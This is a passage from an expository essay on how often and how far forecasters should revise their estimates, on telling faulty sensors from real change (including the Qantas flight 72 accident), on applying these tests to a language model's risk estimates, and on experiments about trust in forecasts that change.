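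The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, giving about half the participants an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and updating on new information. Trained people were 8 to 10 per cent more accurate. Their steps were 12 per cent smaller, although the training had not recommended small steps, and they revised about 15 per cent more often, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that smaller steps accounted for 29 per cent of the gain in accuracy and more frequent revision for 17 per cent, but the margin of error on the second figure includes zero. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the researchers assigned only the training at random. Learning to start from a base rate may make people more accurate and also leave them less to revise, without the smaller steps causing the gain in accuracy.

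The tournament gives some reason to trust people who revise often, since a person who revises has usually noticed something. That reason is weaker for programs, because one that recalculates every two minutes will produce a new figure whether or not anything has happened.

Small revisions may also be a less reliable sign of accuracy when a danger is real. On questions where the expected state of affairs did not simply last until a deadline, the link between revision size and accuracy was about two-thirds weaker and could have been due to chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of these questions, so the result is imprecise. But a dam about to fail is this kind of case, and a good forecaster would have to make a large revision quickly. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fields where single events change everything, such as sport or drug trials.

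### Who moves too much

Large steps might be justified if the news was dramatic, so step size alone can't show whether forecasters moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin tested this by applying the theorem about movement to the first three years of the same tournament, with 3,408 forecasters and almost 600,000 estimates. The forecasters moved 20 per cent more than their gain in certainty justified.

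Careless typing or rounding could produce extra movement, but to explain this much, the random error in an estimate near 50 per cent would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Excess movement also persisted among people who gave more estimates than average, with a correlation of 0.71 between their excess in the first half of the year and in the second. An overseer who has seen a reporter's estimates move too much for months therefore has good reason to expect that to continue.

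Excess movement was related to the size of forecasters' revisions and hardly at all to their number. Atanasov and colleagues measured it by subtracting each series' initial uncertainty from its movement, which should leave zero on average. The result averaged 0.006 for people who made small revisions, close enough to zero to be chance, and 0.074 for people who made large ones. The same subtraction gives 0.49 for the dam system, but that is a single series, and the group averages include some extreme series.

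Some forecasters revise their estimates too little. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, using the results of similar situations over about ten years. When a batter for San Diego tied a game in the eighth inning in May 2008, its estimate for his team jumped from 26.8 to 59.6 per cent. Augenblick and Rabin found that, over 11,753 games, Fangraphs' estimates moved about 7 per cent too little, despite jumps like that one. One possible reason is that baseball had changed. If teams with a late lead now hold on to it more often than they used to, a program that relies on old games will underestimate their chances until the end.

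Betting prices came closer to the standard. Augenblick and Rabin treated the odds on Betfair, a British betting exchange, as probabilities, and found 4.6 per cent more movement than the standard allows across some 286,000 sporting contests. The excess fell to 1.2 per cent when they left out the very smallest bets, so much of it was noise from tiny trades rather than changing opinion.

### Testing one revision against the next

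The movement test can detect a problem but not identify it. Economists have two older tests that distinguish forecasters who react too little from those who react too much. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time. A weaker version requires only that forecasters make full use of their own past forecasts. Successive revisions to a forecast of the same event should then be uncorrelated, because the next revision should average zero whatever the last one was.

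The second test compares each revision with the error that remains after it. If forecasts tend to be too high after upward revisions and too low after downward ones, the forecaster is overreacting.

As an example, take 200 events that all start at 50 per cent. Good news arrives about 100 of them, and 70 of those happen. Bad news arrives about the other 100, and 30 of those happen. Three forecasters all reach the correct figure in the end, but by different routes. On good news they go as follows:

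| Forecaster | Estimates | First revision × second | Error after first revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 50, 60, 70 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 points too low |
| efficient | 50, 70, 70 | 20 × 0 = 0 | none |
| excitable | 50, 80, 70 | 30 × (−10) = −300 | 10 points too high |

Bad news moves the estimates by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the products are the same. The average product is positive for the cautious forecaster, zero for the efficient one and negative for the excitable one, and the correlation has the same sign. For the second test, economists fit a straight line to the errors against the revisions, where an error is the outcome minus the estimate. The cautious forecaster's line has a slope of 1, because an upward revision of 10 points leaves the estimate 10 points too low. The excitable forecaster's line has a slope of −1/3, because each point of upward revision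 leaves the estimate a third of a point too high.

Professional economic forecasters have tended to revise cautiously. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Earlier, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions and concluded that forecasters absorbed news slowly, which suggested they disliked large, rapid changes. The tournament volunteers, by contrast, changed their forecasts too much, so overseers have no single human tendency to correct for. Professionals may have reasons to avoid looking inconsistent that volunteers lack.

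The dam system's revisions were +35, −30, +45 and −35. Multiplying each by the next gives −1,050, −1,350 and −1,575, which are all negative, like the excitable forecaster's. But three products are weak evidence, because a coherent reporter whose estimate was equally likely to rise or fall each time would reverse direction three times in a row in one case out of eight. A run of rises doesn't prove that a forecaster is slow either, as the asteroid estimate of early 2025 showed.

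Both tests therefore need many series. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on British inflation, tests whether errors are related to earlier revisions, using seven inflation figures with about 23 monthly forecasts each. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling several events makes Nordhaus's test more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts.

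Both tests are also less reliable for rare dangers. In a year when no dam fails, every estimate above zero looks too high and every rise is eventually reversed, so even a sound system would seem to overreact. Only cases in which the estimate rises and the dam fails would correct that impression, and a short record may contain none. An engineer would learn more by testing the system's estimates of more common events, such as whether seepage will exceed a certain rate.

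The tests also differ in what they can detect. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who treats every signal as 20 per cent stronger than it is. Given 100 series of estimates, the movement test detected the fault 62 per cent of the time, while the correlation test, which compares neighbouring revisions, detected it only 14 per cent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin expect the correlation test to do better with a forecaster who overreacts and then quickly corrects the mistake, like the excitable one above.

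### Jumpy weather forecasts

Meteorologists have the same problem with forecasts of hurricanes and high winds, which they update repeatedly as the day approaches. They call a forecast jumpy if it changes a lot between updates. Fowler (2011), in *Is Change Good*, observed that everyone recognises jumpiness on sight but that meteorologists made very little use of objective measures of it. She tried several of the economists' tests on example weather forecasts. The movement test requires a probability, but a correlation between revisions can also be calculated for forecasts of wind speed.

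Suppose one service's four successive forecasts of Saturday's strongest gust are 60, 90, 60 and 90 kilometres per hour, while a rival's are 60, 70, 80 and 90. Ignoring their direction, the changes total 90 for the first service and 30 for the second, so most people would call the first one jumpy. Multiplying each revision by the next gives −900 every time for the first service and +100 for the second. If the second service's forecasts always climb like this, it is also inefficient, because it could have forecast 90 sooner. Forecasts can therefore look consistent because the forecaster is holding back new information.

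Jumpiness is also a poor measure of inaccuracy. If Saturday's gust reaches 90, the jumpy and smooth services were both wrong by an average of 15 over their four forecasts. A service that forecast 60 all week would have been steady but wrong by 30 every time. Fowler treats consistency as a separate part of forecast quality, because people who plan early have to redo their plans whenever the forecast changes. In the tournament, people who often made large revisions, probably the nearest human equivalent of a jumpy service, were less accurate than those who often made small ones but more accurate than those who seldom revised.

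### Overreacting to weak evidence

Whether people revise their estimates too much or too little depends partly on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a playing card and asked them to judge which of two decks it came from, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. When the decks were nearly identical, so that the card was very weak evidence, people treated it as more than twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very different, they treated it as about two-thirds as informative as it was. People switched from overreacting to underreacting when a card pointed to the right deck 64 per cent of the time.

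The proposed explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how much it matters. They therefore assume its strength is roughly moderate, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news. In line with this, people whose answers were more erratic showed the pattern more strongly, and practice reduced it. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) also let participants pay for signals, and the participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

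Because a card game resembles an arithmetic test, the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each shot. Fans gave a basket in the first quarter, which is weak evidence about the result, about 1.6 times the weight it deserved, and a basket in the last quarter less than two-thirds. Betting prices on about 260,000 contests in five sports also moved too much early on and, for the most part, too little near the end. Prices of options on the American stock market showed the same pattern, moving back and forth for months while traders learned almost nothing about the final result. The market evidence is less direct than the experiments, since prices can move for reasons other than changes in belief, but it involves professionals and large sums.

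This may explain why forecasters in the tournament revised their estimates too much overall, yet their final estimates would have been slightly better with larger revisions. Both would be true if they overreacted to minor early news and underreacted to decisive news later.

Overreaction is therefore most likely in a stream of minor updates. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that when no new information reached the sports markets, prices still moved about as much as a rise of 3 percentage points followed by a fall of 3. Small errors like this can also accumulate. Suppose the dam's gauges produce 100 trivial readings in a day, 60 slightly worrying and 40 slightly reassuring, and each should raise or lower the odds of failure by 3 per cent. Someone who starts at 5 per cent and weighs the readings correctly ends the day at about 9 per cent. If they treat each reading as twice as strong, they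 end at about 15 per cent, and their estimate moves roughly four times as much along the way, because movement is measured by squaring each step.

Now suppose the seepage water turns cloudy, which should raise the estimate from 5 to 40 per cent. Someone who gives that sign two-thirds of its proper weight will raise the estimate only to about 22 per cent. That person would find a day of trivia almost as alarming as a serious warning.

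## How do engineers tell a faulty sensor from a changing world?

Engineers who build monitoring systems can often measure how much weight a new piece of information deserves, while people usually have to guess. The maker of a pressure gauge tests it against known pressures, so its users know roughly how large its errors are when it is working properly. They can use that figure to work out how surprising a new reading is and how much it should change an estimate.

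### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Suppose the dam has a pressure gauge in its foundations, and a computer predicts each reading from the earlier ones and the reservoir level. It predicts 100 kilopascals for the next reading. Engineers measure the size of the errors in both the prediction and the gauge by their variance, the average squared error. The variance is 16 for the prediction and 9 for the gauge, so typical errors are about 4 and 3 kilopascals.

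The gauge then reads 104. Engineers call the gap between the reading and the prediction, here 4, the innovation. The computer moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction of the innovation. That fraction is the prediction's share of the total variance, 16/25 or 0.64, so the new estimate is 102.56. Its variance is 5.76, lower than the prediction's or the gauge's. Combining sources this way is called sensor fusion, and the best-known method is the Kalman filter.

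Engineers also use the innovation to check whether a reading is plausible. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so innovations should have a variance of 25 when everything works. Dividing each squared innovation by that variance gives the normalised squared innovation.

| Reading | Innovation | Squared | Divided by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 97 | −3 | 9 | 0.36 |
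| 130 | 30 | 900 | 36 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, these scores follow a chi-squared distribution, and 95 per cent of sound readings score below 3.84, which corresponds to a gap of 9.8 kilopascals in either direction. The readings of 104 and 97 are well within that limit. A gap of 30 kilopascals is six times the typical size, and a bell curve would produce one that large only about twice in a billion readings.

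A 95 per cent limit also fails one sound reading in twenty. A working gauge that reports every minute would fail the test 72 times a day. Designers can raise the limit to 10.83, which only one sound reading in a thousand exceeds, but then a fault that shifts the reading by 15 kilopascals will usually pass.

### Has the gauge failed, or has the pressure risen?

The computer assumed that the gauge was working normally and that the pressure was changing in its usual way. A score of 36 shows that one of these assumptions is wrong. A loose cable that adds 30 to the reading and a crack that adds 30 to the pressure both produce a reading of 130 and therefore the same score, so engineers can't tell them apart by adjusting the limit.

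Many systems discard readings that fail the test. This protects the estimate from loose cables, but it also throws away the first sign of a failing dam. Accepting the reading would instead make the estimate jump to 119.2, and if the cable was loose, the next sound reading of 100 would then fail the test.

A second gauge nearby, with its own cable and power supply, helps a lot. If it also reads 128, the pressure has probably risen, because two separate gauges rarely fail in the same way at the same time. If it reads 101, the first gauge is probably faulty, although a very local leak could also explain the difference. When the two gauges disagree and the prediction is poor, the engineer may not know which gauge is right. This is one reason aircraft carry three of many instruments.

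Later readings help too. If the reading returns to 100 a second later, a fault is more likely, because water pressure in a dam's foundations does not normally jump by 30 kilopascals and back within a second. If the readings stay near 130 and vary by the usual few kilopascals, the pressure may really have risen, though a gauge that had lost its calibration would give similar readings. If they stay at exactly 130.0, the gauge is probably stuck, since a working one would show its normal small errors.

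A slow change can show up in the sum of several innovations even when each one passes the test. When the computer's assumptions are right, innovations average zero and none of them helps to predict the next, much like the revisions of a coherent reporter. Suppose four innovations in a row are 5, 4, 6 and 5. Each passes, with scores from 0.64 to 1.44. But they add up to 20, and the sum of four independent innovations should have a variance of 100, so the sum scores 400/100, or 4, and fails. Something is drifting, but the engineer needs other evidence to tell whether it is the gauge or the dam.

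### Faults that come and go

Once the engineer suspects the gauge, she has to decide whether to replace it. Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri, in *Online Diagnosis and Recovery*, distinguish three kinds of fault in computer components. A permanent fault lies inside the component and produces an error every time the component runs. An intermittent fault also lies inside the component, but it produces errors only some of the time. They tend to recur often, and the fault may eventually become permanent. A transient fault has an outside cause, such as a burst of electrical interference, and leaves the component undamaged.

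Engineers should replace a component with an intermittent fault but can keep one that has suffered a transient fault, and a single error looks the same in either case. Pizza, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults*, note that published figures for the number of transient faults per permanent one range from 4 to 1,000, so replacing a component after every error would waste a lot of good equipment. Airlines and telephone companies often replace modules that then pass every test in the workshop. But passing doesn't prove that the fault was transient, because an intermittent fault may not recur on the test bench, as with the suspected circuit of June 1980.

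*Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults* (Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni, 2000) analyses the alpha-count, a simple method that uses each component's record of errors. Each component's score starts at zero. If a check finds an error, the system adds 1 to the score. If it finds none, the system multiplies the score by a fixed number between 0 and 1, so that old errors gradually count for less. When the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the fault as lasting and takes the component out of service.

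Here is a short run with a multiplier of 0.8 and a threshold of 2:

| Check | Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | 0 + 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | correct | 1.00 × 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 3 | correct | 0.80 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | error | 0.64 + 1 | 1.64 |
| 5 | correct | 1.64 × 0.8 | 1.31 |
| 6 | error | 1.31 + 1 | 2.31 |

The system removes the gauge after the third error. If ten correct results had come between each error and the next, the score would never have risen above 1.12. With these settings, a gauge that produces one error after every three correct results reaches the threshold at its sixth error, but one that produces an error after every four never reaches it.

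Engineers must choose settings that suit the errors they expect. A multiplier closer to 1 catches rarer intermittent faults, but it also lets unrelated transient faults add up. Serafini and colleagues point out that if checks come too quickly, one disturbance counts several times. In the example, two errors in a row are enough to remove a gauge, so interference that lasted through two checks would remove a healthy one. Longer gaps between checks avoid this but leave a faulty gauge in service for longer.

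Serafini and colleagues tuned a method of this kind for prototype car and aircraft systems. It could isolate components whose hidden faults produced an error only once in ten hours on average, and it almost never removed a component because of transient faults. This depended on the systems being able to tolerate brief outages. Bondavalli and Grandoni (1998), in *A new heuristic to discriminate between transient and intermittent faults*, found that a second threshold improves the alpha-count and makes it easier to tune. With two thresholds, a component whose count crosses the lower one goes out of service temporarily and can return if it works properly.

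### How likely is a lasting fault?

Pizza and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a component is broken, which an engineer can't read off an alpha-count such as the gauge's 1.31. At each check they consider three hypotheses: the component is sound, it has a transient fault, or it has a permanent fault. They treat an intermittent fault as a permanent one that sometimes lets correct results through.

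Their method repeats two steps. Before each check, it allows for new faults. A component with a permanent fault keeps it, while any other may develop a permanent or a transient fault, with probabilities that come from the component's known failure rates. After the check, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observed result if that hypothesis were true:

new probability = (old probability × chance of the result) ÷ (sum of these products over all three hypotheses)

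In one example, a processor goes through 20 checks a second. It develops a permanent fault about 1.2 times in 100,000 hours and a transient one ten times as often. A permanent fault causes an error in 70 per cent of checks and a transient fault in 30 per cent.

In ten billion checks of such processors, each after a long run of correct results, the processor would have a permanent fault in about 2.4 checks and a transient one in about 17. The permanent faults would cause about 1.7 errors (70 per cent of 2.4) and the transient ones about 5 (30 per cent of 17). So when an error appears, the probability that the fault is permanent is 1.7 out of 6.7, or 25 per cent.

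The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as other versions of the example show:

| Assumptions | Chance of a permanent fault after one error |
|---|---|
| every fault causes an error at every check | 9% |
| faults sometimes let correct results through, as above | 25% |
| the checking process also misjudges one result in a billion | 10% |
| transient faults are also 100 times as common as permanent ones | 3% |

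In all four cases, a second error straight after the first raises the probability above 99 per cent. Pizza and colleagues assume that a transient fault has ended by the next check, so without a lasting fault, two errors in a row would require two rare transient faults within a twentieth of a second. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for many systems, and Serafini and colleagues reject it for theirs, where a disturbance can easily outlast a round of checks.

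Correct results lower the probability of a permanent fault again. In the 25 per cent case, each one cuts the odds to roughly three-tenths of what they were. The probability falls back between errors if the processor gives more than about 17 correct results for every error, and climbs towards certainty if it gives fewer. If the checks pass half of all wrong results, that threshold rises to about 45 correct results per error.

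However, a run of correct results can't bring the probability of a permanent fault to zero unless the test always detects such faults. Pizza and colleagues give the example of a processor that runs a thorough test once an hour. A permanent fault develops in about 12 of every million hours, and each test has a one in ten chance of missing it. So even after a perfect record, there is a chance of about 1.2 in a million that a fault appeared in the past hour and the test missed it. Including older faults that several tests have missed raises this to 1.3 in a million.

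A year of sensible reports from the dam system also gives only limited reassurance. The system could have broken last night, or it could have a fault that appears only when the reservoir is very high, which a year of low water would not have revealed.

Pizza and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the decision about what to do. An engineer should replace a component when the expected loss from keeping it is greater than that from replacing it. Suppose the loss is 10 for keeping a broken gauge and 1 for replacing a good one. At a 25 per cent chance of a permanent fault, the expected loss is 2.5 for keeping the gauge and 0.75 for replacing it, so she should replace it. At 3 per cent, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.97, so she should keep it.

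### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a faulty sensor unit caused an Airbus A330 to dive twice while flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs what happened.

The plane had three of these units. Each sent the flight computers figures for speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall.

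At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began to mix brief false values, or spikes, with its correct ones. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew heard warnings that the plane was stalling and that it was flying too fast. The figures on the captain's display fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so the captain used those to fly. The crew received no message instructing them to switch off unit 1's air data, and they had no reason to think the fault could affect the controls.

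At 12:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizontal. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but the plane did not respond for about two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A gentler dive followed at 12:45:08. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

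The computers had several defences against faulty angle-of-attack readings. They compared the three units' values 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those values strayed too far from the median (the middle one of the three values), the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's value stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they used the next average without comparing it with the median.

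A spike that arrived exactly then could get through, as it did in Airbus's simulation of the first dive:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| before the first spike | normal | 2.3° |
| first spike | false | 2.3° (held) |
| rest of the 1.2 seconds | normal | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike | 50.6° (false) | 26° |

The 26 is the average of 50.6 and unit 2's correct reading of 2.3. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, so the median would have stayed close to 2.3. At 26 degrees, two separate stall protections together gave almost the strongest nose-down command the computers could give. A spike large enough to push the average above 30 would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a mode with only one of those protections.

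The computers filtered out nearly all of unit 1's spikes. But the rule for rejecting a unit took no account of earlier spikes, and each spike lasted less than a second, so the unit could fail repeatedly without being rejected. An alpha-count would have kept a running score of the errors, with older ones counting less, and with suitable settings it would probably have excluded the unit. Airbus's later redesign removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check on whether each unit's angle of attack oscillates. A unit that fails this check is excluded for the rest of the flight.

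The same unit had behaved this way on the same plane in September 2006. The crew received a stream of warnings for half an hour, until they switched off the unit's air data. Mechanics then tested the unit, found no fault and returned it to service. The ATSB concluded that the unit probably had a slight hardware weakness that some rare event could trigger, which would make the fault intermittent. The investigators did not blame anyone for missing it, because minor equipment faults are common and this one had not affected the flight. In December 2008, after Airbus issued a new procedure, another crew with the same problem switched off the air data within 28 seconds, and their plane did not dive.

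Unit 1 also tested itself during the flight. It marked nearly all its data on the plane's orientation and motion as invalid, but it sent the false angles of attack as valid. Many of the spikes probably arose when the unit labeled the value of one quantity as another, after its check for impossible values. Most of the spikes would have passed that check anyway, because they were within the permitted range.

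### When sensors agree and are wrong

Airbus had introduced the 1.2-second hold because of a different problem. Sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right of the fuselage, and sensor 1 sat on the left. During a test flight in 1991, sensors 2 and 3 both gave wrong readings for a time, so the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Any majority rule can fail this way when a single cause makes several components fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

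Suppose the pressure under the dam rises to a dangerous level on one day in 1,000, and a gauge falsely reports such a rise on one day in 100. In 100,000 days there are 100 real rises and about 1,000 false alarms, so when the gauge reports a dangerous rise, the rise is real about 9 per cent of the time. If a second gauge gives false alarms just as often but independently of the first, both will give false alarms on only about 10 of those days. When both report a rise, it is real about 91 per cent of the time.

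Now suppose that a tenth of the false readings come from a power supply that the gauges share. The power supply alone causes false alarms on both gauges on 100 days, and independent faults add about 8 more. When both gauges show a rise, it is now real only about 48 per cent of the time. If every false reading had a shared cause, the second gauge would add no information, and the figure would stay at 9 per cent.

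Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, says that two of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors stuck during the cruise and did not move again before the crash. They stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the aviation website Code7700. These were plausible values for level flight, and the crew did not notice. The crew later slowed the plane to check the system meant to prevent a stall, and lost control.

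At least two of the three sensors froze for the same reason. Workers had rinsed the plane without shielding the sensors properly, and water got in, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. An overseer who compared those two would have found their readings steady and within half a degree of each other. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice crystals also blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and made several sources of speed data unreliable, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. In that case the flight control system did reject the data.

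Software can be a common cause too. The A330 had three main flight computers, any of which could take over from another. After the first dive over the Indian Ocean, computer 1 gave up control of the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose, and computer 2 was in charge during the second dive. It ran the same method on the same data, so it made the same mistake. Airbus's safety assessment had identified only one way for a false angle of attack to cause such a dive, two units failing at once, and had put the chance of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour. That estimate may have been sound, but it did not cover a pattern of spikes that nobody had thought of.

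Agreement is therefore the strongest evidence when the sources have little in common. An engineer who doubts a pressure gauge learns more from an inspector looking at the seepage water than from another gauge of the same model on the same cable. The direct satellite and radar data of June 1980 were independent in this way.

### What carries over to a language model

A language model that estimates the danger at the dam resembles a sensor in some respects. Asking it the same question several times, known as resampling, is like reading one gauge repeatedly. Averaging the answers reduces random error but not any error they all share. Two models trained on similar text may share a mistake, and even two very different models will agree on a false alarm if both take their data from the same broken gauge.

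Models, like sensors, can have different kinds of fault. An odd answer may come from an unlucky choice of words that will not recur, or from a lasting weakness that only certain questions bring out. Overseers can't tell which from a single trial, so they need a record of errors over many questions. They also have reason to be careful with a model's assurance that it is working properly, since unit 1 marked its false angles as valid.

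The innovation test is much harder to apply to a language model. The engineer could divide by 25 because she knew how large the normal errors of the gauge and the prediction were. Nobody has specified how large a language model's errors should be when it is working normally, and they may vary from one subject to the next. She also can't compare the model's 40 per cent with the true probability that the dam will fail, because by the end of the day she knows only whether it failed.

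She could use the spread of the model's answers as a substitute. Suppose that on ordinary days, repeated answers to the same question have a variance of 64, or a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The difference between two answers then has a variance of 128. A jump from 5 to 40 per cent gives a score of 35² ÷ 128, or about 9.6. This is well above 3.84, which suggests that chance alone didn't cause the jump.

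That calculation is only rough. Probabilities near 5 per cent have little room to fall, so their errors can't follow a bell curve. The variance also comes from ordinary days, and the model's answers may vary far more when the gauges show something unusual. Most importantly, the spread measures only how consistent the model's answers are, and consistent answers can be wrong, as were the readings from the frozen sensors near Perpignan, which had no spread.

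Pizza and colleagues' method faces a similar difficulty. It requires figures for how often lasting faults develop and how often they cause errors, and in their own examples the answer ranged from 3 to 25 per cent as such figures changed. For a language model, the engineer would have to guess them. The ATSB observes that mechanical devices generally fail in known ways, while software failures are harder to predict. The A330's computers followed detailed written requirements and engineers had tested them extensively, yet a flaw went unnoticed for 16 years of service. A language model has no comparable document listing what it should do with every pattern of readings.

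The engineer knows the gauges' normal errors, so she can still apply the old tests to them. If the model's estimate jumped just after a gauge did, she can compare that gauge with its neighbours and check its history. If all the gauges stayed within their normal range and no other news arrived while the estimate went from 5 to 40, then 10, 55 and 20, the swings probably came from the model or from how someone questioned it.

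## Do people trust a forecast less when it changes?

An engineer with spare gauges and good records can often test whether a change in the estimate came from the dam or from the model. Most people who receive a forecast can't run such tests, so they may judge it partly by how much it changes. Weather forecasters have long worried that the public will trust them less if they keep revising their forecasts, and NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, recommends consistency. Until recently, almost no experiments had tested whether this worry was justified.

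### Snow forecasts that changed overnight

*The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) reports four experiments in which University of Washington students advised schools on whether to close for snow. In each round, the students saw two forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. They were supposed to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. They started with a budget of points, some of which they could turn into cash. They lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open on a day with six inches or more.

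The first three experiments used invented forecasts. In half of the rounds that counted, Tuesday's forecast repeated Monday's. In the other half it differed by one or two inches. Tuesday's forecast was exactly right half the time and two inches off the other half, whether or not it had changed. After learning how much snow had fallen, students rated their trust in that week's forecasts from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely):

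| Experiment | Students | Steady, right | Changed, right | Steady, wrong | Changed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.54 | 3.29 | 3.10 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 158 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

Changes and errors both lowered trust, but errors lowered it more. In the three experiments, a change lowered trust by an average of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.35 points respectively, and an error by 0.42, 0.39 and 0.45. The third experiment, where changes lowered trust the most, makes the fairest comparison because it is the only one in which every change, like every error, crossed the six-inch line at which the right advice flips.

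A forecaster with new data often has to choose between changing the forecast and leaving it wrong. In all three experiments in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020), people trusted forecasts that changed and were right more than forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong, though in the third the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Burgeno and Joslyn therefore advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

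The students may have trusted a changed forecast less partly because it revealed an error. Even if Tuesday's forecast proved right, a change from Monday's meant that Monday's had been wrong. But the students also rated Tuesday's forecast before they knew the outcome, and they still rated it 0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points lower when it had changed.

Students also gave their own estimates of the snowfall. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by at most 0.13 inches. The students treated the new forecast as a replacement for the old one, which is the right way to treat an update from a coherent reporter.

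The students trusted a changed forecast a little less, but the change also made them more careful. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was for only 4 inches, they closed the schools 23 per cent of the time if it had changed and 9 per cent if it hadn't, although Monday's forecasts averaged 4 inches in both cases. Strategic Air Command reacted similarly in June 1980, when it doubted the missile counts but still sent its crews to their aircraft.

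### Does stating a probability help?

For the fourth experiment, Burgeno used forecasts from a real storm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. The 398 students went through 130 rounds, in which the forecasts changed by up to 8 inches and were off by up to 10. Half the students also saw the probability of six inches or more of snow, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often that much fell.

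Trust did not fall this time when a forecast changed, although the researchers had expected a loss that seeing a probability would soften. Each inch of change reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7 per cent, while each inch of error raised them by 15 per cent. Those odds were 20 per cent lower among students who saw probabilities. Errors also harmed their trust slightly less, with each inch raising the odds by 14 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the other students. Students who saw probabilities also made better decisions about when to close.

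The gain in trust from changes may be specific to this storm. Most of the changes were upward, and the larger ones tended to come with heavier snow. Burgeno suggests that students may have expected a rising forecast to keep rising and trusted it more when the snowfall matched that expectation. This would not increase trust in a forecast that rose and then fell back.

Half the students in the first experiment had also seen probabilities, without any benefit. The probabilities ranged from 30 to 60 per cent, but six inches or more fell in half the rounds whatever probability was shown. Burgeno suspects that this unreliability cancelled the benefit. If so, adding a probability to a warning helps only if the probability is well calibrated, and nobody can assume that a language model's estimate is.

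None of the four experiments included more than one revision, so no forecast could reverse direction. The dam system's estimate reversed three times in ten minutes. The snow results therefore show how people react to a single update, but are much weaker evidence of how they would react to repeated reversals.

### Forecasts that disagree at the same moment

Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, gave 349 students the same task, but with two forecasts side by side from different companies. An error cut trust in a forecaster from 3.51 to 2.40. Disagreement with the other company had no clear effect on trust overall, but, as with successive forecasts, it led students to expect a wider range of outcomes and to decide more cautiously.

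When the forecasts came from different sources, the students gave weight to both in their own estimates, but when one source updated its forecast, they mostly followed the latest. Both habits are sensible, since a second source adds information, while a newer forecast from the same source usually includes the information behind the old one. But if the dam system's successive estimates were only random draws, averaging them would be better than following the latest.

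### A chatbot that corrects itself

Unlike a weather forecast, a chatbot can admit that it was wrong and explain why. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether this protects the chatbot's credibility. The study recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made small talk and then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

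| Who corrected the error | Trust in Drew (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) | Fall in false belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, as the differences in the last column could be due to chance. But people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. Several took the correction as a sign of honesty or of an ability to learn.

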